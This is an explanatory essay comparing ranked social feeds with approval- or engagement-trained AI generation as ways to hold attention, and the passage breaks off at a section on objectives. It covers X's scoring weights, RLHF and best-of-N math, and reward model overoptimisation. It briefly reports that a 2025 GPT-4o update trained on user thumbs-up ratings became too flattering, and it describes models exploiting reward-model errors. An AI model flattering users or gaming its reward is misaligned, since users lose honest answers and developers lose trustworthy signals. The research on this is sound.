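# Ranking other people's posts versus generating tailored replies as ways to hold users' attention

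## How a feed chooses posts and how an assistant learns from approval

A social media feed is a stream of posts that software chooses for each user. TikTok, Instagram and X all open on one. When a user opens the app, the platform scores posts made by other people for that user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Engineers call this ranking. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a new reply to every message. This is the most familiar case of generation, which means producing new text, images or video for a user instead of choosing existing items. The assistant's developer can also change how it writes by training it on which replies people approved of.

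Ranking posts and generating tailored replies can both hold a person's attention, and researchers disagree about which does so more strongly. The disagreement depends on three measures that are easy to confuse. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, watch time, replies, conversation length and return visits. Retention is the share of users who still use the product after a set number of days. Approval is a user's stated judgement of a reply, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two replies. The same person can be high on one measure and low on another. For example, someone may argue with strangers on a feed for hours, tell a survey that the evening was a waste, and delete the app a week later.

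### From the candidate pool to the screen

Most platforms keep their ranking code private. X, then called Twitter, published much of its code in March 2023 and has released new versions since, so outsiders know more about how its feed works than about most others. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describe Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok as variations on one design: predict how likely the user is to act on each post, then favour the posts with the highest predictions. The platforms differ in the actions they predict. Facebook and Instagram predict taps and viewing, with separate predictions for stories and for posts. TikTok predicts likes, comments and watching, and its two key metrics are time spent and continued use.

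A request begins when the user opens the app. No system can run its best model over every existing post before the screen fills, so the software first gathers candidates from the candidate pool, the set of existing posts the feed can choose from. X (2026) describes two sources in its code documentation. Posts from accounts the user follows come from a store of recent posts. Posts from strangers come from a similarity search, in which one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the software retrieves the posts whose lists match the user's most closely. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports roughly 1,500 candidates per request in the 2023 system, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 in the 2025 version.

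Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted words. For each remaining post, a larger model predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, according to X's documentation of May 2026. Most of these actions are positive (liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author), but the list also includes "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. In 2023 engineers defined hundreds of input features by hand, such as whether a post had an image or how many followers its author had, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The system that X released in January 2026 replaced them with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares.

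The software now has a column of probabilities for every post and needs one number to sort by. It takes a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is the weight the company has given that action, and so on through all k actions. Unwelcome actions carry negative weights. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In X's 2023 release a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5, so a given predicted probability of a reply added 27 times as much to a post's score as the same probability of a like.

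The table compares three invented posts for one user. The last two columns give each post's score under the 2023 weights and with the reply weight cut to 5.0, as in the weights X published in August 2026. The other two weights stay fixed to show the effect of that cut.

| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of a dog | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.355 | 0.270 |
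| A provocation about a referee | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.465 | 0.210 |
| A news story | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.285 | 0.200 |

For the dog photo under the 2023 weights, the sum is 0.5 × 0.40 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.355. The provocation ranks first under those weights because it has a 3% chance of a reply. When a reply is worth 5.0, the dog photo ranks first, though the user's tastes are the same in both columns.

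I chose these posts to be close, so the example exaggerates how much one weight does. Li and Gao re-implemented X's ranker, trained it on posts from the 2024 US election and applied the new weights. The order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new orders, where 1 means they are identical. Posts that are likely to draw replies are often likely to draw other reactions too, in which case the relative weights of those reactions have little effect on the order.

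Negative weights can have a larger effect. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author worked through the August 2026 code with an AI tool, gives the weight on a report as −234. Its figures deserve some caution for that reason, although its reply weight of 5 agrees with Li and Gao's. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that our user will report the provocation, the score falls by 0.234, from 0.210 to just below zero, and the post drops to last. The weight is so large because it multiplies a prediction about one viewer, and reports are so rare that a small weight would give the prediction almost no influence. It does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, a claim that JOPR also rebuts.

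According to JOPR, the software adjusts the summed scores before setting the final order. It multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 62.5%, a third by 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, so that one prolific author cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. Another pass gives up some score for variety among the top 150 or so posts. Fifty posts remain, a last check removes deleted or rule-breaking ones, and 35 reach the user, with advertisements placed between them.

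Then the software logs what the user does. Each shown post gives one training example per action, labeled 1 if the user took the action and 0 if not. Training lowers the loss −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is the label and p the model's prediction. If the model predicted a 10% chance of a like, the loss is 2.30 if the user liked the post and 0.11 if the user scrolled past. Over millions of examples, the loss is lowest when the predictions match the real frequencies. A post that nobody sees produces no labels, so platforms set aside some space for exploration. X's code can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed, according to JOPR.

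### Training an assistant on approval

The first step in building an assistant is pretraining, in which the developer trains a large neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it hasn't been trained to be helpful. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. The developer then teaches it to answer by training it on sample conversations in which people or other models wrote good replies.

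Approval enters after that. The developer has the model write two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one. People are more consistent at choosing between two replies than at giving a reply 7 out of 10, which is the main reason for the format. A few tens of thousands of choices are too few to steer the model through every possible conversation, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It takes a message x and a reply y and outputs one number, r(x, y). The link between those numbers and human choices is

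P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A reply with a reward of 1.2 against a rival with 0.4 should win 69% of the time, since σ(0.8) is 0.69. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible by lowering −ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the recorded pairs. This formula is an old one in ranking, and up to this point the assistant's developer has built a ranker. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the same expression among the standard losses for recommender systems, with an item the user interacted with in the winner's place.

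The difference comes with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system by trial and reward. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more probable and the others less so. Left alone, this drifts towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with:

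maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The standard distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each reply is then proportional to its old probability times e raised to the power r/β. Suppose an assistant has only three ways to answer someone who shares a business plan. It is blunt 60% of the time, balanced 30% and warm 10%, and the reward model scores these replies at 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6. With β at 0.5, the new shares are 16%, 40% and 44%. With β at 0.25, they are 2%, 21% and 77%. In both cases the warm reply goes from least common to most common, though nobody wrote a rule favoring it. The model then gives such replies even to people who have never rated anything.

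Approval is only one source of reward. Developers also train assistants on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and code that must pass tests, and use models to grade replies against written principles. Human preference has more influence on replies that have no checkable answer, such as advice, comfort or a view on someone's business plan.

It also matters whose preferences the model learns from. OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022, an early and influential example of this method, learned from the choices of paid contractors. Contractors work from written guidelines, often judge conversations that somebody else began, and have no stake in the answer. The guidelines can require them to prefer a true but unwelcome reply to a pleasant false one, and the developer can check their work. Users who tap a thumbs-up know what the conversation was for, which contractors have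 to guess, but they follow no guidelines, may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct, and may simply enjoy agreement. Only a minority of users rate anything, and they are not a random sample. However, their ratings are free to collect and come from real use. OpenAI added thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering.

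### Best-of-N selection

A developer can use a reward model without any reinforcement learning. The assistant writes N drafts of its reply, y₁ to yₙ, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the winner:

shown reply = the draft yᵢ with the highest r(x, yᵢ), for i from 1 to N

This is best-of-N selection. Hou and colleagues define the ordinary recommendation task in almost the same way. Given a user u and a set of candidate items, a system computes f(u, i) for every item i and shows the K items with the highest values. Best-of-N is the same ranking procedure with the drafts as the candidate items, the reward model as f, and K set to 1. Its candidates are written by the model for one message and discarded afterwards.

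Picking the highest-scoring draft cannot show users a reply that the model never drafts, but it can make a rare kind of reply common. A style that turns up in 10% of drafts appears at least once among eight drafts 57% of the time, and among sixteen 81% of the time. If the reward model favours that style, users will see it about that often. The returns shrink as the number of drafts grows. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 drafts lies on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3, and each step takes four times the computing of the one before. Reinforcement learning uses the extra computing once, during training, and then gets the higher-scoring reply from a single draft.

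The formula does not require the reward model to predict approval. A company can train it on which replies kept people typing, and Chai, a companion-chatbot app, has tested this kind of selection on its own users. A feed can also sort by more than engagement. X's score already mixes a little approval in with the clicks, because a tap on "not interested" is a stated judgement, and JOPR notes a place in the feed for a survey. A company can therefore choose which signal to pursue separately from whether to rank posts or generate replies.

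### Why engagement stands in for retention

A company usually most wants to know whether people will still be using its product next month, but it cannot train a ranking model on that directly. If a user opens X ten times a day for thirty days and gets 35 new posts each time, that is 10,500 posts, and the only outcome to learn from at the end of the month is whether the user is still there. The data do not show which posts affected that outcome. By contrast, a like or ten seconds of watching is recorded immediately and is tied to a particular post.

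Changes in retention are also hard to measure in experiments. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Say that 40% of new users are normally still active after thirty days, and that a change to the ranking might raise this to 40.2%. By the usual rule of thumb, the company needs about 960,000 users in each group to detect the difference reliably, and it must wait the thirty days. A change in clicks or minutes watched often shows up in a smaller test within days. Cooper and Arnao add a commercial reason for using actions: they are a reliable sign of attention, which is what an advertising business sells. They also explain that stated preferences count for less because few people answer platforms' surveys, while predicted engagement comes with far more data.

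Engagement works as a substitute for retention as long as the things that raise it also bring people back. It fails when a post attracts clicks but disappoints the people who click. YouTube had this problem with misleading titles and thumbnails, and in 2012 it moved its recommendations from counting clicks towards counting watch time. Watch time has a milder form of the same weakness. Cooper and Arnao compare the feed to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and keeps refilling it, though the guest had meant to eat less.

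Approval is also a proxy for how useful a reply is. A thumbs-up records how the reply seemed when the user read it, but the business plan it helped with may fail six months later. A company that sells subscriptions to an assistant can learn more from a month of renewals than from a thumbs-up, but it can't tell which replies led users to renew.

### The two systems side by side

Feeds and assistants also change at different speeds. A feed responds to what a user did minutes ago, because recent actions are an input to every prediction, though JOPR finds that X may reuse a set of scored posts for three minutes before computing a new one. The company can also change the weights without retraining anything. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted in 2023 that platforms adjust such weights often and that Twitter had already changed its published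 file once. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of successive releases, reports that X's weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. An assistant adapts to the current conversation at once, since everything said so far is part of its input. But the habits it learned from approval stay fixed until the developer trains and releases a new version. Best-of-N is quicker to change, because the developer can replace the reward model without retraining the assistant.

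Some systems both rank and generate. A chatbot may rank its own drafts, and a feed may include generated items, as the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has done with videos. TikTok uses a generative model to find posts that other people made, as an extra source of candidates for its feed. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) gives A/B test gains of about 4.1% in engagement with the content categories the model served and 0.01% in engagement overall. Because the model works at the retrieval stage, it belongs with ranking even though it is generative. X's transformer also belongs there because it only scores posts, although its design came from a language model.

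| | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the content | Other users, publishers and advertisers | The model, for this user and this message |
| How many options exist | A finite pool, cut to a few thousand candidates or fewer per request | No fixed list; one draft, or N drafts under best-of-N |
| Which signal comes back | Mostly engagement, on nearly every post shown, with a little stated feedback | Choices by paid raters and thumbs from some users; engagement too, if the company trains on it |
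| How fast the system changes | Predictions within minutes, weights within weeks | Within a conversation at once; trained habits only with a new version |

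## The case that generation is the stronger lever

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this view in 2025, soon after Google released Veo 3, a model that generates short video clips with sound from written descriptions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes his post at length. Karpathy describes TikTok as a system in which creators learn what people like and a ranking algorithm learns which video to show to whom. He calls this combination "a very, very poor optimizer", though he grants that people are already addicted to the result.

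Suppose a man who films himself restoring old axes gets 40,000 views for one video when he usually gets 25,000. He has to guess whether viewers liked the axe, the music or the opening shot, and testing his guess takes another day of filming. A generated video is the output of a differentiable calculation, meaning that software can work out how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would change the video. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, uses this to adjust all the numbers at once to improve a chosen score. Karpathy expects companies to choose engagement, advertising clicks or even the widening of viewers' pupils as the score. He adds that rewriting the prompts and keeping whatever works might be enough, without changing the network.

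This was a prediction about systems that nobody had yet built, and he gave no measurements. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, goes further and suggests that AI video could push teenagers from three hours of watching a day to twelve, and that a network built for the purpose could be 10 or 100 times as addictive as anything people can think of. These multipliers deserve little weight, because the newsletter had already predicted programs "100X more powerful" than TikTok's in August 2022, when its author says he was thinking of recommendation algorithms. The hundredfold figure is therefore not specific to generation.

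By 2026, this view had supporters with the resources to act on it. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January that Meta's AI would come to understand users and "generate great personalized content" for them, according to TweakTown's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI generated content is the future of social media*. In July, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said that Meta's image and video models would add a "nearly infinite" third set of content to the two that already existed, one from people a user follows and one from creators the user does not follow. He was defending a quarter in which Meta spent $31.1 billion on capital investment. His finance chief, Susan Li, credited that quarter's growth in time spent on Instagram largely to better recommendations.

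People who dread the outcome often predict it too. *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, a 2025 position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, compares the coming products to heroin and argues that generation shortens the time between a user's reaction and the next piece of content to a few seconds. The technology news site 404 Media has long predicted a feed of generated material on any subject a user might want, and repeats the prediction in *The Hyperpersonalized AI Slop Silo Machine Is Here*.

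The arguments that generation holds attention better than ranking all rely on some mixture of three claims: that the pool of existing posts is finite, that a generator can produce content nobody has made, and that feedback can change generated content itself, while a feed can only change where existing posts appear. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### The pool is finite

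If C is the candidate pool and a(u, i) is the appeal of item i to user u, then

best possible ranking result = the highest a(u, i) among the items i in C

Adding items to C either raises this ceiling or leaves it unchanged, so the claim is true by definition. The disagreement is over how much C is missing.

Recommendation researchers argued for generation before video models worked well. *Generative Recommendation* (2023) argues that existing human-made items may not meet users' varied needs, and that clicking is a passive and inefficient way for users to show what those needs are. Its proposed system has an AI editor that reworks existing items and an AI creator that makes new ones, and users can give it instructions in ordinary language. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) disputes the assumption that a relevant and engaging item exists for every user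 at all times. Its system generates images to suit a user's past ratings, without requiring a prompt. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), working at Kuaishou, make the same complaint in *Recommendation as Generation*. They think the shortage of suitable items is worst where interests are unusual or change quickly, because the ranker then returns the closest item it has.

People constantly add new posts to the pool, so it shouldn't be treated as fixed. Li told Meta's investors that over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. Some of the new posts are AI-generated. 404 Media describes makers of cheap AI content moving into ever narrower niches, including the deadly floods in Texas, because ranking algorithms will find an audience for almost anything. In that case, generation supplies posts for those niches and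 the feed works as it did before.

The gap is easiest to see in text. No one has posted comments on the business plan that a user wrote this morning, and no one will. A feed might offer that user a good general post about business plans, but that is a much weaker substitute for comments on the plan itself than a funny dog video is for a slightly funnier one.

### Reaching content nobody has made

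Cheng and colleagues show how a company might make a video that its existing pool lacks. Their software, from Kuaishou, gives each existing video two strings of codes, one for its content (the things and topics in it) and one for its creative style (rhythm and atmosphere). A recommendation model uses the user's history to predict the codes of the video the user would want next. Earlier systems used the predicted codes to look up an existing video. Kuaishou's system passes them to a language model that writes shot-by-shot instructions, and other models plan the pictures, sound and effects.

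Even one code for content and one for style would allow 67 million combinations, and the actual code sequences can be longer. Many combinations will match no existing video, so a system that can only retrieve videos must return a near match. But generating videos is expensive, so Kuaishou stores them under their codes to spread the cost over many requests. This in effect creates another pool of videos, made on demand, and users whose predicted codes match can receive the same one.

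It is less certain that generators go far beyond what people have made. Olivia Moore, an Andreessen Horowitz investor who ran a TikTok account of generated clips, described her results in *The Hyperstitions of Moloch*, a 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. Veo 3 did well from a one-line prompt on any kind of video already common on YouTube, which she attributed to its probable training data. Her own idea, clips of dragon eggs cracking open, did not catch on, while her version of an existing trend for slicing glass fruit did best. She needed about eight attempts to get one usable fruit clip, and she thought many creators would lose money at the prices of the time.

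That is one hobbyist's account, and prices and models have changed since. Still, it's a useful correction to "nearly infinite". A company can afford to make and check only a limited number of videos, even if a model could produce them endlessly, and the videos that most easily come out right resemble what people have already filmed.

### Feedback that changes the content

When a user scrolls past a post on X, the software lowers its estimate of how much that user wants similar posts, but the post itself doesn't change. Feedback can still affect future posts if the author notices the poor numbers and writes differently, but the author sees only a few totals and has to interpret them.

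Platforms already partly close this loop by letting viewers' clicks determine a video's cover, though the video itself doesn't change. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes software that picks the cover frame with a bandit, a method that tries several options on live users and gradually sends more traffic to whichever draws the best response. A separate model of visual quality supplies the starting guesses, so that early viewers aren't shown the bad frames. A/B tests across the platform showed statistically significant gains on the homepage.

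aransentin, a user of the forum LessWrong, predicts the remaining step and calls the product "hyperslop". A platform would connect an optimiser to the generator's settings, which might be readable ones such as colour saturation and cuteness or opaque numbers inside the model. The optimiser would try a change, keep it if an A/B test showed more engagement, and start the next test, perhaps with separate settings for each subgroup of users or, if content became cheap enough, for each person.

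This appeals to people who run large platforms because they have enough viewers to run many such tests. Suppose half of viewers finish a clip and a change in colour might raise this to 50.5%. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting the difference takes about 160,000 viewers in each group. A platform that showed test clips to 100 million people a day, one test each, could run around 300 tests daily. The axe restorer can run perhaps one, with no control group. However, these tests find only small improvements to the current recipe. They would miss a funny idea that nobody has had yet, because they only vary existing settings.

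The claim about seconds in the "heroin" paper is separate from Karpathy's claim about gradient descent. A generator can react within seconds, as an assistant does within a conversation, but gradient descent needs a training run. A company may want both, and even within those seconds, the last training run will still shape how the generator reacts.

### How far training must move the average

A simple model gives a sense of how large these advantages are. It assumes that the appeal of posts to one user follows a bell curve and that a ranker can see each post's appeal exactly. The best of 1,000 posts is then on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9. If the appeal of an assistant's replies follows the same bell curve and the assistant shows the best of four drafts, that reply is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean.

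Without further training, the assistant does much worse than ranking. To match ranking with the smaller pool, training must raise the appeal of its average reply by about 2.2 standard deviations, making its typical draft more appealing than 98.6% of posts. To match ranking with the larger pool, the increase must be about 3.8 standard deviations, making the typical draft as appealing as the best post in roughly 14,000.

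The case for generation is strongest here, because in this model reinforcement learning can produce both shifts, large as they look. A ranker gains less and less from a larger pool. Going from a thousand posts to a million raises its result from 3.2 to 4.9, and going to a billion raises it only to about 6.1. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling in the model. If the reward is the appeal itself, the ideal solution given earlier moves the whole bell curve up by 1/β, so a penalty strength β of about 0.45 gives the shift of 2.2, and 0.26 gives 3.8. The gain therefore comes from training the generator on feedback, and even an infinite pool adds little. On this reckoning, Karpathy's optimiser is a stronger argument for generation than Zuckerberg's "nearly infinite universe".

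Real systems can only predict an item's appeal. The correlation between predicted and actual appeal, ρ, is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than chance. If both follow bell curves, the item with the highest predicted appeal has an average actual appeal of ρ times the figures above.

| Correlation ρ | Best of 4 replies | Best of 1,000 posts | Best of 1,000,000 posts | Shift needed to match 1,000 | Shift needed to match 1,000,000 |
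|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Noise in the predictions shrinks both gains, which narrows the gap the assistant has to close. But the same noise affects its training, so raising the average predicted score by 1 raises real appeal by only ρ. If predictions are equally good on both sides, training must still raise the predicted score by 2.2 to match ranking 1,000 posts.

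The ranker's predictions are probably better, because it learns from what this user did with thousands of earlier posts, while an assistant's reward model learns mostly from other people's choices. If the ranker's correlation is 0.5 and the reward model's is 0.3, the predicted score must rise by 4.4 to match the 1,000 posts, twice as much as before. Both correlations are invented, but a small difference in prediction quality clearly matters as much as a large difference in pool size. The column for a million posts also overstates the ranker's advantage, since X's best model scores only the roughly 1,500 candidates that a cruder search passes to it.

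The model leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions favour ranking while others favour generation. For example, posts and replies may vary by different amounts. Four drafts from one language model answering one message tend to resemble each other, so picking the best one tends to gain less than 1.0. Posts come from millions of people with different skills, and a few are so much better liked than the rest that a bell curve may underestimate how well the best ones do.

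However, a reader uses up the best posts. A user who opens the app once sees 35 posts, and the top 35 of 1,000 average about 2.2, where the single best reached 3.2. Someone who opens it ten times sees 350. If nobody added new posts, those 350 would average about 1.1, hardly better than the best of four drafts from an assistant with no extra training. The ranker therefore depends on a steady supply of new posts, so the daily turnover that Li reported probably matters more for a heavy user than the total size of the pool. A generator can always produce another item, but if its training raises the average by favouring one style, it will produce that style every time, and people tire of jokes they can predict.

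There is also no common unit for measuring the appeal of a dog video and of good advice on a lease. Comparing ranking with generation makes most sense when the two products compete for the same moment of a user's time, as feeds of human-made and generated clips do.

### What training on engagement involves

Karpathy's phrase for the last step is that a company can optimise generated videos "directly" against engagement. By the chain rule of calculus, the improvement that gradient descent needs is a product of two parts:

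effect of the network's numbers on engagement = (effect of the video on engagement) × (effect of the network's numbers on the video)

Karpathy is right that the company can compute the last part, since it owns the network and can differentiate it. The other part depends on how a viewer responds. Nobody can compute how a slightly redder sunset in the fourth second would change the chance that a particular person keeps watching, so the company can't compute the full derivative.

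Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each video, so it works even though the viewer's response can't be differentiated. Real viewers could supply the scores, but each trial takes up a person's attention, gives one noisy score and may annoy them, and training needs a great many trials. Developers therefore usually replace the viewer with a reward model, which scores a video in a fraction of a second and can be differentiated if needed.

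A feed platform's ranker already works much like a reward model, because it predicts how each user will respond to each video. Kuaishou combines real clicks with its ranking model's predictions in the reward for its generator. Cheng and colleagues maximise user feedback on the condition that the video matches the predicted interest and its quality holds up, instead of simply adding all the signals together. When the generator starts to fail a condition, the software automatically raises the penalty. The system went live in advertising, where the company reports revenue gains of up to 1.87% in A/B tests.

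Those conditions guard against over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a predicted score after the real quantity it stands for has stopped rising or begun to fall. A reward model is accurate on the kind of output it has seen, but it scores some outputs too high and others too low. Training favours the outputs scored too high along with those that are really better. At first, most of the gain in predicted score comes from real improvement. Once the generator has made the easy improvements, a growing share comes from exploiting the reward model's errors.

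In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write summaries that scored highly on a reward model, which predicted human preferences. They varied how strongly the training optimized for that score. People liked the summaries better at first, but with further optimization they liked them less, even though the predicted scores kept rising.

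Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the shape of the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point, so they let a large reward model of six billion parameters play the part of the human. Its choices served as training data for smaller reward models, from three million to three billion parameters, and the researchers optimised a language model against each of the smaller ones while the large one kept the true score. They measured the pressure by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model. The true score followed two simple formulas:

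best-of-N selection: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the true score under best-of-N rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, then falls back to its starting value at d = 5, while the predicted score remains high. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks. In the experiments, the penalty for straying from the starting model did not improve the true score at a given distance and worked like stopping early.

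The bell-curve model above has no such peak, because noise reduces the gain from each unit of pressure but more pressure always helps. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso explain when more pressure keeps helping. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high predicted score while being no more useful than the model it started from. The three researchers tested openly available reward models and found them consistent with light tails, which is encouraging for Karpathy's optimiser. But their proof assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true value, and the summaries that people disliked show that real training can still go past the point where more pressure helps.

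Some newer methods have the same problem even though they skip the reward model and train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that quality still rose and then fell with these methods, and it often began to drop before training had gone through the data once.

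A company can move the peak further out by showing the new output to real users, recording what they do and retraining the reward model on the results. Each round needs new exposures to correct the mistakes that the last one exploited. Kuaishou's platform has over 400 million daily users who react to nearly everything they see. An assistant's developer gets ratings from only a minority of users, so it has far less data to retrain on. The argument for generation is therefore most persuasive when the company that has the generator also runs a feed, which supplies both the audience for the trials and the model that predicts their results.

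## The case for ranking, and the case that the objective matters more than the method

Meta has the audience, the ranking models and the generator, yet Susan Li credited better recommendations for much of Instagram's recent growth. People who doubt that generated replies hold attention better make two separate arguments. The first is that ranked feeds hold people better because the posts come from other people and arrive without a request. The second is that the objective, meaning the quantity a company trains its system to increase, matters more than whether the system ranks or generates. No named author seems to have made the whole case for ranking, which draws on research on social influence, studies of chatbot use, and companies' own remarks.

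### Posts from other people

A platform that ranks users' posts gets its material almost free. If a thousand people film their dogs and one film is wonderful, the platform stores all thousand and shows people that one. The users cover the expense of making the other 999, whereas a company that generates videos pays for every attempt.

Google cut the price of Veo 3 to $0.40 per second of video in September 2025, so an eight-second clip cost $3.20. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of ChatGPT's ads had fallen to $25 per thousand views by June 2026. A feed that earned that much and showed one ad for every four clips would make 0.625 cents each time someone watched a clip, so a clip would need 512 viewings to cover its cost. A clip made for one person and watched once would have to cost about 500 times less. The $3.20 was a list price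 for outside customers, and the argument weakens every year as video generation gets cheaper. It hardly applies to text, which costs far less to generate.

Posts also come with an audience, and people treat other people's choices as evidence of what deserves their time, an effect called social proof. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let about 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. Others were split into eight groups and also saw how many earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. With visible counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different groups produced different hits. Seeing that a song was popular therefore made visitors more likely to download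 it.

Friends have a stronger effect than strangers. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already said they had voted. A smaller group saw the reminder without the pictures. In *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked public voting records and found that the version with pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while the version without them had no measurable effect.

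Neither experiment measured time spent in an app, but they suggest that a video made for one viewer loses something because nobody else has seen it and no friend has reacted to it. A generated clip shown to millions of people can collect likes and comments like any other, so a lack of social proof is a weakness of private content much more than of generated content in general. News of people the user knows is harder to replace. Software can invent a story about a cousin's new baby, but the user wants to hear about the real baby, and somebody has to post that news.

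If the posts matter this much, the ranking may matter less than its defenders suppose. In late 2020, researchers working with Meta moved a group of consenting Facebook users to a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with the usual ranking spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Ranking therefore added about a quarter to their time (1.73 / 1.37 ≈ 1.26). Facebook at that time relied heavily on posts from friends and followed pages. TikTok mostly shows videos from strangers, and a list of the newest ones would be nearly unwatchable, so ranking probably adds much more there.

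### Opening an app with nothing to ask

A feed fills the screen as soon as the user opens it, while an assistant usually opens on an empty box and the user has to think of something to type. Most people who type something have a task in mind. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of conversations and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. About 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, fewer than four each per day, whereas opening X once shows a user 35 posts.

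Companies that sell assistants describe them in the same way. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT "with clear goals", such as choosing software or planning a renovation. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says the most useful exchange might be short. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap has no reason to continue the conversation once it is fixed.

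This is a good argument about time spent but a much weaker one about retention. Someone who asks an assistant two questions a day for ten years spends little time on it but is a very well-retained user, and OpenAI now claims more than a billion weekly users. An assistant also doesn't have to open with an empty text box. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, which does research overnight and shows the user a set of cards in the morning without a prompt.

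Companion chatbots are the clearest exception. People open Replika or Character.AI to talk to a character, so there is no task to finish that would end the conversation. The small percentages for ChatGPT don't cover these apps. Even within ChatGPT, 1.9% of 18 billion weekly messages is about 340 million. The task-use argument describes how most people use general assistants today, but it gives little reason to think that generated conversation can't hold people when a company builds a product to do that.

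### Changing the objective

Supporters of the objective view claim that changing a product's objective while keeping its method alters how people use it more than changing the method while keeping the objective. They therefore think both camps are comparing the wrong things.

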